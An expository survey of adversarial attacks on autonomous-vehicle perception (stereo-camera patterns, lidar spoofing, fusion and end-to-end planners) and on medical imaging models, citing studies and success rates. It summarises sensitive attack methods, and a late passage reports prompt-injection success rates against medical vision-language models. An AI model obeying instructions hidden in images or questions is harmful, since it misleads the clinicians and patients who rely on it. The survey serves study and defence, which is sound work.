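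Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that small effects of pixel sampling and calibration can determine which match is selected, and that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the result precisely. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

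The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A small pattern in the right place can be enough to cause a perception error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same error with no attacker present.

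The attack worked on three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, which compare parts of the two images by fixed rules and have no learned weights. The fragile features, random starting weights and training bias discussed earlier cannot explain why BM and SGBM failed. They may play some part in the neural networks' failures, but the ambiguity of the stripes is a simpler explanation because it affects every method that looks for similar patches, and adversarial training alone may not fix it.

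Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues compared the similarity scores of the competing matches so that the software could recognize an ambiguous pattern and suppress the false depth. For the neural networks, they modified the models themselves to fix the cause of the error rather than adding training examples.

An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), exploited the same matching step using two strong light sources. Each produced a bright spot in the stereo images, and the software matched one spot with the other as if they were the same object, which created a false obstacle close to the camera. *DoubleStar* attributes this to algorithms that match shapes and colours in plausible positions without higher-level understanding of the scene.

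Some attacks disrupt a camera's image processing before any depth estimation or classification begins. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them to keep both bright and dark areas visible. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes how pulsed light can reach only some of these exposures, which violates the merging software's assumptions. The pulsed light put a Wyze camera into its low-visibility mode in all 10 trials, while steady light and light that flashed at random frequencies never did. Wyze makes home security cameras, so the result demonstrates a weakness in this type of processing but does not prove that the attack works on a car. Cameras that capture the full range of brightness in one shot are outside the attack's scope.

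### Lidar

Lidar measures distance more directly, by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that pulses sent at many angles produce a *point cloud*, from which the car's software detects objects. In a *spoofing* attack, an attacker aims a laser at the sensor to replace real echoes with false ones. *Injection* adds objects that are not there, and *removal* hides real ones.

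Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, extended both types of attack to a car travelling at 60 km/h on a private road. Their survey of earlier physical tests found none at more than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. The new equipment tracked the car from 110 metres and removed objects from its lidar data with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, so the car would barely have room to stop once an object reappeared.

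Newer lidars are harder to spoof. Some randomize the timing of their pulses, and some use *pulse fingerprinting*, which checks whether an echo came from the lidar's own laser. Manufacturers added fingerprinting to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but it also blocks many attacks. An attack designed to get past fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. Sato and colleagues argue that a more complex check would require more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range.

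In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and ran into a mock car. They ran this test at 5 km/h to protect the facilities, whereas a person drove the car in the high-speed tests. They therefore demonstrated long range and high speed in one experiment and a failure of the whole driving system in another. It is plausible that the two would combine, but this was not tested. The high-speed attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

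Electromagnetic signals can also interfere with lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used them to hide objects from a lidar on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 167 of 200 attempts from within 4 metres while the car's angle kept changing. It takes less careful aim than a laser, but the attacker has to stay very close.

Spoofing can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position. Self-driving cars often locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a stored map. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three matching algorithms it attacked. That is wider than a typical lane, so a car could leave the road even if its planning and steering worked correctly.

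Most of these attacks produce a false measurement, which the software then interprets correctly. If an attacker's laser has removed a parked car from the point cloud, even a perfect classifier cannot detect the car. Finding the error requires a check at the sensor itself or a comparison with other sensors.

### Combining sensors

Many autonomous vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar so that data from one sensor can correct errors in another. In *late fusion*, the car detects objects separately in the camera and lidar data and accepts a match when the two detections overlap enough. An attacker has to fool both sensors at the same place and time. How much this protects the car depends on the task. Lidar data can reveal a camera error about where a truck is, but they are little help in checking the number on a speed-limit sign, because it is printed on a flat surface.

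Few studies have tested attacks on sensor fusion. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted a single type of sensor, with little real-world testing. The exceptions include objects designed to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once, and false lidar points placed to match the camera image. Khan and colleagues also simulated their own attack, which combined infrared light with lidar spoofing to create phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence.

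They conclude that attackers can turn redundancy into a weakness. That is fair if the software accepts any object that two sensors both detect, but a digital simulation avoids the hardest part of such an attack, coordinating two signals on a moving target. With so few tests, it is also uncertain how well fusion would resist a simpler attack on one sensor.

### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

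In traditional driving software, one module detects objects and another plans a path. An *end-to-end* system uses a single model that learns to turn sensor data into a path, so there may be no separate sign reader or object detector to attack. Many recent end-to-end systems score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the highest-scoring one. The best candidates often have similar scores, so a slight change in the scores can make the car take a different path.

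In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked end-to-end driving agents in CARLA without access to the models' internals. They simulated sound waves that shake a camera and blur its images, electromagnetic interference that distorts the images, and digital changes that add ghost objects. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning each driving decision affected the next image. Closed-loop tests are more realistic than tests on recorded video because an early mistake can put the car in a situation that the recording does not contain. They can also show whether the agent recovers from such a mistake.

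Vision-language driving models include a language model that describes the scene and explains each decision. The explanation may help a passenger understand the car's behaviour, but it is based on the same images as the decision, so an attack on the images can corrupt both. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compared several camera-only models in CARLA by placing adversarial patches in the scene while the models drove. The attack kept the patches within physical limits and optimized them using only the models' responses.

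*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that attacks designed for object detectors target low-level components and therefore transfer poorly to vision-language models, which also reason about the scene. It presents a camouflage pattern that causes several such models to give wrong driving commands. The pattern scored 30% better than earlier attacks on the study's own measures and worked from different viewpoints.

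An attacker who cannot study a car's model could design a patch on another model and hope that it transfers. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines this risk across model architectures. Under both earlier explanations of transfer, patches should transfer most easily between models with the same image encoder, because those models share its features and the way it stores them. Cars whose developers build on the same public encoder may therefore share a weakness.

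So far, this evidence is weaker than the evidence on sign readers or lidar. A simulator can draw a patch directly into the scene, without a printer or a real lens, and research models differ from the systems that manufacturers sell. Some of the newest attacks are purely digital. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, makes changes that people cannot see, but an attacker would first have to get them into the car's software. Given the results of the commercial sign tests, success rates from these studies may not carry over to cars on the road.

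### Use outside research

Researchers staged all the attacks on driving described here, usually with their own vehicles or in simulators. There appears to be no confirmed case of a malicious adversarial attack on a car on a public road. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a car that misreads a sign under attack behaves just like one that misreads it by accident, and light or laser attacks leave nothing behind.

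In 2023, activists in San Francisco used a cruder method to stop robotaxis, placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars correctly detected a real obstruction, so the cones were not adversarial examples.

Adversarial patterns have also been tested on public streets as a way to avoid automated tracking. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how Bill Swearingen had a patterned 2009 Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock surveillance camera. Swearingen says that the test succeeded and that the patterns, developed at home over a year and about 31 million trials, defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried. The test was not an attack on a driving system, but a pattern that hides a car from a roadside detector might also hide it from the detector in another car, creating a danger its owner never intended.

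## When a perception error becomes an accident

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. An object detector is safety-critical in a car that uses its output to decide when to brake, but not in an app that sorts photographs. Whether a detector's error does harm depends on the rest of the car. Researchers therefore distinguish an error in one component from a *system-level effect*, a change in what the whole machine does, such as driving past a stop sign.

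### From detection to braking

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. If the detector misses the sign, the error passes through these stages:

1. The detector lists the objects in each frame with a confidence for each, and the software discards the least confident ones. The sign is not on the list.
2. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames. It starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row. In between, it predicts where the object should be, so a short gap does no harm.
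3. Sensor fusion compares the camera's objects with lidar, radar and sometimes a stored map. Lidar cannot read a sign, but a map may already include it.
4. The planner chooses a path and a speed. If no earlier stage has restored the sign, the planner has no reason to stop.
5. The controller brakes. From speed $v$ with deceleration $a$, stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which is about 20 metres for hard braking at 6 m/s² and 36 metres for gentler braking at 3.4 m/s².

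A perception error has no lasting effect if it ends while the car still has room to stop. If the car detects the sign again only 15 metres before the line, it will cross the line at about 18 mph even under hard braking.

Tracker settings vary widely. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested one tracker from Autoware.AI that starts a track after 3 detections and deletes it after 5 misses, and another from a research paper that starts a track after 4 detections and deletes it after 40 misses. If a detector misses 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing any given five frames is about 3 in 10 million. If an attack hides the object in 90% of frames, the chance is 59%. Tracking therefore removes most random errors but not persistent ones. It can also prolong a false detection. At 20 frames per second, a tracker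 with a limit of 40 misses keeps a phantom object for two seconds after the detector stops reporting it, and a car at 56 km/h travels 31 metres in that time.

Some attacks cause harm by delaying a system's output, without making it mislabel anything. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes SlowTrack, which slows down camera-based perception and caused crashes in 95% of attempts.

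### The case for concern

The argument that adversarial examples are a safety problem has four premises, each open to an objection:

- Attackers can produce the errors on demand. An ordinary failure may happen on an empty road, but an attacker can choose a busy junction. The objection is that most demonstrations gave the attacker full knowledge of the network, and that published sign attacks did much worse against commercial cars.
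- The errors come with high confidence. GoogLeNet was more confident in "gibbon" than it had been in "panda", so a rule that discards uncertain detections would have kept the error. However, a car can also check a detection against earlier frames, a map or another sensor, and these can contradict even a confident error.
- The errors repeat across vehicles that run the same model. When one person misreads a sign, the next driver usually reads it correctly, but a pattern that fools one car may fool every car of that type. On the other hand, a pattern on a sign affects only the cars that pass it, and the manufacturer can update the whole fleet once it finds the cause.
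- Average-case testing rarely encounters them. Random variation almost never produces a harmful pattern, so a car can complete millions of test miles without meeting one. But passengers rarely meet one either, and if nobody attacks, average risk is the right measure.

Confidence matters least of the four, because a hidden object produces no detection, so there is no confidence score to check. An attacker's degree of control over the outcome matters more, and experiments can measure it.

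### Changing distance and angle

Early evidence suggested that attackers had little control over a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed and rephotographed them. At half a metre, YOLO detected signs altered by a multi-step attack only 45% as often as unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, the figure was 96%, because the fine pattern had blurred away. They also fixed altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it once labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to protect a car.

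Their attacks were optimized for a single view, so the experiment could not show how well an attack designed for movement would work. Contrary to their overall finding, a one-step attack on a sign classifier, which produced a coarser pattern, worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

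Within months, three of the four researchers answered the question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made patterns that fooled two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, across whole video sequences, as well as physical objects that fooled detectors, though the changes had to be large. Like Eykholt's stickers, these results show that movement alone does not defeat attacks, but they do not show that a car would fail to stop.

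### Published attacks in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car break the law. They printed full-size signs and filmed them on the road from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance band, then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers.

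The attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances, but the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The averages were misleading. The 71% came from an attack on YOLO v2, an old detector that could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. It already missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, averaged in the same way.

The newer YOLO v5 shows more clearly why the car stopped. These are the shares of frames in which it detected the sign:

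| Distance to the sign | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Published attack | 100% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Redesigned attack | 95.7% | 52.8% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

At 35 mph, the attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is about 20 metres away. The published attack worked well at distances beyond 30 metres but failed between 20 and 25 metres, so the car detected the sign in time.

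Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they trained the patterns on each sign size in proportion to how often it appears as a car approaches, whereas earlier attackers had trained on all sizes equally. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ spans $s = Lf/D$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. A sign is 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is 100 pixels wide. Second, they excluded distances too short for the car to stop or too long for it to detect the sign.

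The redesigned attacks raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. When they targeted YOLO v5, the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph, it detected the sign in time in at least 90% of runs. Slower driving helped because the car can stop within about 10 metres at that speed, and the attacks work less well at close range.

The finding that published attacks caused no violations also depends on the car's settings. With gentler braking at 35 mph, the published attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in up to half of the runs, depending on the tracker. The car then has to start braking about 36 metres from the sign, a distance at which the detector found even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. The finding does not extend to pedestrians. A published pattern printed on a T-shirt led to simulated collisions in about 47% of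 runs in its original form and in 82% after it was redesigned.

The simulation may understate how long an attack can hide a sign, because it treated missed detections as independent from frame to frame, whereas real misses cluster in consecutive frames. But it also made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker knew the detector's weights and that the car had only a camera.

### Later tests of whole driving systems

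Later attacks exploited the tracker. In a *hijacking* attack, a false detection leads the tracker to follow the wrong position, and the error then persists. *ControlLoc* (2024) did this with a printed patch, which hijacked perception in 77.5% of tests with real vehicles. In simulation, the attack caused a collision or needless emergency stop 81.3% of the time.

Other attacks still failed at the system level. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian carrying an adversarial image made a driving model report nonexistent stop signs, but the car never stopped for them in ten runs.

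End-to-end planners have no separate tracker to correct mistakes. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several such planners on recorded drives. Changing the pixels of every frame individually produced a collision rate of 38.4%, while one fixed patch, which is closer to what a real attacker could do, produced 13.6%. "Attack success" is a poor substitute for counting collisions, because on one drive a patch with a random texture counted as a 100% successful attack on one planner without changing its collision rate.

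Sahu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on two driving agents that use sensor fusion. They disturbed the cameras but not the lidar or other sensors, and the driving score still fell by up to 99%. Occasional disturbances were enough to cause severe failures. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, so a low score need not mean a crash. A car that finishes the route but hits two pedestrians scores 25, while one that stops safely after 1% of the route scores 1.

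An attacker can also try to fool camera and lidar together by altering an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the laser echoes. One physical change can defeat both sensors without the precise timing that a combined light and laser attack needs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of this attack, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by Cao and colleagues, as a reason not to treat a lidar cross-check as a fundamental defence.

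Some cars may also receive data from other vehicles, which gives an attacker another way to attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that forged shared data so that a stopped vehicle seemed to be outside the car's lane. The car braked late in 4 of 10 simulated cases, which cut the time to collision from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. The study's defence detected the forgery in all 22 runs in which it was tried.

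### Transfer as a common cause of failure

Engineers add backup components hoping that they will not fail together with the originals. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several components at once, as when a flood reaches both a pump and its spare.

Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object one time in a million. Now suppose an attack always fools the first detector and transfers to the second 30% of the time. Both fail in 30% of attacks, which is 300,000 times the ordinary rate. If a share $a$ of all encounters are attacks, the overall rate of double failure is

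$$0.3\,a + (1-a)\times 10^{-6}$$

If 30% of the attacks that fool one detector also fool the other, one attack in every 300,000 encounters is enough to double the rate at which both miss. The 30% is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since about half of the ordinary PGD attacks in Nakkiran's experiment transferred. Even the attack Nakkiran built to avoid transferring, which still transferred 0.8% of the time, would defeat both detectors 8,000 times as often as independent misses would. Ordinary misses are not fully independent either, because fog and glare affect both detectors.

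The second detector's protection thus depends on how well attacks transfer to it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify two main factors: how vulnerable the target is in itself, and how complex the substitute model is on which the attacker develops the attack. They confirmed both on a wide range of linear and nonlinear classifiers. A linear approximation helps to explain them. If the attacker makes an L2 change of length $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

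$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A vulnerable target has a long gradient. A complex substitute may have a gradient full of peculiarities that the target doesn't share, which makes the cosine small. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* similarly suggests that attacks overfit to the model used to create them, since they nearly always succeed less often against other models.

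Two detectors are less likely to fail on the same adversarial example if both are robust and their gradients point in different directions. Training the same architecture twice on the same photographs does little to achieve this. Using a camera and a lidar should help more, although an object with an adversarial shape can still affect both. Cars in a fleet run identical networks, so an attack on one can work on the others without having to transfer between different networks.

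Ordinary errors, which involve no attacker, can repeat across a fleet in the same way. On 5 November 2026, for example, three driverless Waymo taxis entered the same construction closure on a California freeway, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

### The driving record

Driverless cars nevertheless have a good safety record. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

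The human figure is corrected upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million earlier Waymo miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police.

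The evidence is strong for the driving it covers, but Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after the construction closure and another incident in which a car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there was no collision. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so older miles may have been driven by a different system from today's.

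The record measures *average risk*, meaning harm per mile under the conditions the cars happened to meet. *Worst-case risk* is the harm that an attacker could cause by choosing those conditions. If the cars met few or no attacks, the record provides almost no evidence of how they would respond to one. If they encountered an attack once in every 100 million miles, and one encounter in ten caused an injury crash, the expected total over the whole record would be 0.27 injury crashes, too few to detect among the roughly 182 that occurred.

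More miles would not solve this problem, because the frequency of attacks depends on people's motives and can change suddenly. A published method that works on a popular car could make attacks more common without any change to the car. Still, the record is relevant to the decision to use these vehicles, because isolated attacks would not cancel their advantage over human drivers. Attacks would have to cause more than three injury crashes per million miles to do that, over four times Waymo's current rate from all causes.

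### Simpler sabotage

An adversarial example is usually a poor way to cause a single crash at a particular junction. An attacker can remove or cover the stop sign instead. This takes no knowledge of neural networks, works on human drivers too, and avoids the difficulty of making an adversarial pattern work on a real road.

The comparison with a stolen sign shows that roads already depend on most people not sabotaging them. Adversarial attacks add danger mainly when they are hard to notice and easy to repeat. People notice a missing sign and report it, but a pattern that fools only machines can stay in place while human drivers pass it safely. An attacker can also target one company's cars and print the same design for many places. A map that stores the sign's position would help whether the sign is stolen or altered.

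### Rare errors without an attacker

Networks that are vulnerable to adversarial attack might also be prone to natural errors. Ford and colleagues found that, for many image networks, vulnerability to attack is correlated with errors in random noise. The same regions of misclassified inputs can then account for both, and an unlucky combination of light, dirt and viewing angle might produce an input in one of those regions by chance. In a car, a brief error of this kind matters little. At 20 frames a second, a detector that fails once in a million frames fails about every 14 hours, and the tracker fills in the missing detection. A natural pattern that stays in view, such as fence slats that can confuse a stereo camera, is more dangerous.

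A network's robustness to small pixel changes is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar situations. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), nearby vehicles moved in ways designed to create rare traffic situations, and the performance of two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, dropped markedly. In one case, UniAD planned an evasive path but still collided. Pixel-level adversarial training might not have helped, because the difficulty came from the other vehicles' behaviour rather than from a disguised object.

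Searching for situations that defeat a particular planner can help fix such errors. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two planners on scenes of this kind, which lowered their closed-loop collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% and from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on difficult scenes not aimed at any planner reduced the first planner's rate to 19.1% but left the second's at 38.8%. In tests on recorded traffic, where other vehicles do not react, the second planner had its lowest collision rate after training on those untargeted scenes, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the wrong training data.

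## Medical diagnosis and aircraft

A driverless car acts on its network's output within seconds, and nobody checks it first. A hospital usually has more time and a clinician to check the result. But medical images are computer files, so an attacker can alter them directly, without worrying about printing, weather or distance. Errors are as dangerous in aircraft as in cars, though an attacker can reach a road sign more easily than a runway.

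| | Road vehicles | Medical imaging | Landing by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could alter the input | Anyone beside the road | Clinic staff, insurers, drug companies, intruders in a hospital's network | People in or near the airport |
| What they would gain | Disruption or harm | Money | Disruption or harm |
| Who checks the output | The driver, if there is one | Usually a clinician | The pilots, if there are any |
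| Time until harm | Seconds | Often days to years | Seconds, close to the ground |

### Fraud as a motive

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued early on that medicine is an attractive target in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and published a version of the argument in *Science* in 2019. They trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Accuracy on clean images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255, reduced all three to zero. Attacks developed on a separately trained copy of each network reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

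The motives they described were financial. Insurers might one day require a network to confirm a diagnosis before they pay, and a dermatologist paid per procedure could then alter images so that the network always recommended surgery. A Florida dermatologist had already received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If regulators accepted a network's measurements as evidence, a drug company could alter chest scans to make a treatment seem to shrink tumours. An insurer could alter images to hide mild eye disease and avoid paying for operations. All three scenarios were hypothetical, and each depended on an institution trusting a network's output.

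Some features of medicine make such attacks easier. Technicians take images in standard positions with standard exposure, so an adversarial change doesn't have to work under many viewing conditions. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong answer on one would raise little suspicion.

### Attacks on newer medical models

Many recent pathology systems use a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on many tissue images, and add a small classifier for each task. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed one fixed pattern that disrupts such models on almost any image. They adjusted the pattern to make the model's internal description of each altered image as different as possible from its description of the original. The pattern could change brightness by up to 20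 levels, which is large for this field.

On images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the pattern reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, the model it was designed on, from 97.4% to 12.3%, about the level of random guessing. The same pattern, designed without access to Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath, also lowered Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. Blurring the images first largely stopped the attack, but it also removed detail that pathologists need, and a pattern designed to account for the blur still worked.

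The damage was smaller when a system combined many patches to answer questions about a whole slide. The average accuracy of one such assistant, SlideChat, fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though Wang and colleagues had designed the pattern using SlideChat's own image encoder. They conclude that combining patches does not remove the threat. That is true for some questions, such as whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors choose treatment. Accuracy on that question fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. But the small average loss suggests that results on single patches overstate the effect on a diagnosis.

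Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are also fragile. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained one on OmniMedVQA, a collection of questions about scans, X-rays and other medical images. It answered 95.4% of questions correctly on clean images and 26.1% under PGD. Before this training, the general-purpose model had scored 78.0% and 59.5%. Training for accuracy seems to have made the model more fragile, possibly because it learned to use faint patterns, though the attack may also have suited the trained model better. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 84.5%, with 91.5% on clean images. Pramana and colleagues tested only PGD and do not state the attack budget, so their figures are hard to compare with others.

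Attackers can also mislead commercial models by transfer, using changes developed on public models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used public versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, to develop changes to 1,000 medical images. They altered only background areas, with a budget of 16/255, and left the diseased region untouched. One model reported a possible tumour in the original version of a brain scan and a normal brain in the altered version. A language model scored how far each answer had shifted to a wrong but plausible diagnosis, giving about 0.75 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 0.47 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores do not measure how often patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

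Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, reported attack success rates on only 18 images of confirmed cancers, so each image accounts for more than five percentage points. With full access to MedGemma, a medical model, their attacks succeeded over 80% of the time. Transferred attacks succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer versions have since replaced all three commercial models.

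### Shared pretrained models

Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly start from a network already trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested whether this shared starting point helps attacks transfer. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is always wrong. In the table, the attacker's network and the target share the same architecture and training data, and the budget is 0.02.

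| Starting weights of both networks | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, under attack | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random, under attack | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Pretraining on ImageNet made attacks transfer better for retinal images and X-rays, where it also improved ordinary performance. For lymph node images, it did not improve performance, and attacks transferred less well. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful for the task, which would make pretrained networks more alike on those tasks.

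Keeping the training data private offers some protection. When the attacker's network was trained on a different half of the same dataset, the AUC of the randomly initialized targets under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for retinas and from 0.41 to 0.67 for lymph nodes. But an attacker may not need medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes fixed patterns, built from everyday photographs, that fooled medical classifiers developed from pretrained networks. A hospital that checks one product with another should find out whether both use the same pretrained model, because a shared model could cause both to fail.

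### Whether clinicians would notice

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test with specialists, used an image generator to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. The altered images misled a diagnostic network in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists, asked only to spot fakes, identified between 29% and 71% of them. These images are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the changes were not small perturbations and altered the visible signs of disease.

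Zhou and colleagues expect small perturbations to be easier to catch, since a radiologist would see that the network's diagnosis contradicts the image. This check requires the radiologist to read the image independently, and it helps least in borderline cases.

There is less evidence on whether clinicians would see the perturbation. Bortsova and colleagues judged by eye that changes of 0.02 were slightly visible in chest X-rays, and that transferred attacks became noticeable before they became highly effective. They recommended a blinded study with medical experts. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, three medical interns rated the quality of altered images and preferred the study's images to those from two earlier attacks. These ratings do not support the paper's conclusion that the changes can deceive experts, because the interns were not asked to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

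### Easier ways to cheat

Someone who can alter a hospital's images can often do something simpler, such as replacing the image, editing the written report or entering a false billing code. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas and X-rays are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can detect a replacement image that belongs to another patient or has been submitted before. A perturbed image still belongs to the right patient and passes both checks. This is a good explanation of why an attacker would perturb an image rather than replace it, but it does not explain why they would perturb an image rather than edit the report or enter a false code.

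Vision-language models are also easy to attack with *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions to the model in the question or the image. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's tests, it succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-5, 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, more often than transferred perturbations did on each model.

Hospitals also have a defence that cars lack. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an imaging device store a hash of each picture, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a pixel. This would expose altered or replaced files. It would not expose a sticker on a road sign or a patch on a medical camera's lens, because both are already in view when the picture is taken. Finlayson and colleagues made patches that worked on any image, and even those developed on another network cut accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks.

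### New scanners and hospitals

Fragility might matter even without an attacker if it predicted that a network would fail on another hospital's equipment. Such failures are common. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested a network trained on tissue images from one scanner on images from another. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderately abnormal cells and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severely abnormal ones. The performance of foundation models still varied between sites in an independent benchmark cited in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*.

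The two weaknesses are plausibly linked. A faint pattern left by one scanner, like the camera noise in the earlier cow example, would be both non-robust and spurious, so a network that relied on it would fail under attack and on a new scanner. But the link may be weak, because many features are either non-robust or spurious but not both.

The evidence is mixed:

- *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested networks trained on tissue images from four hospitals. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 1% to 83% at those hospitals and from 0% to 61% at a fifth, while accuracy on clean images from the fifth stayed high. Robustness therefore carried over to a new site, but this does not show that fragile networks do worse there on ordinary images.
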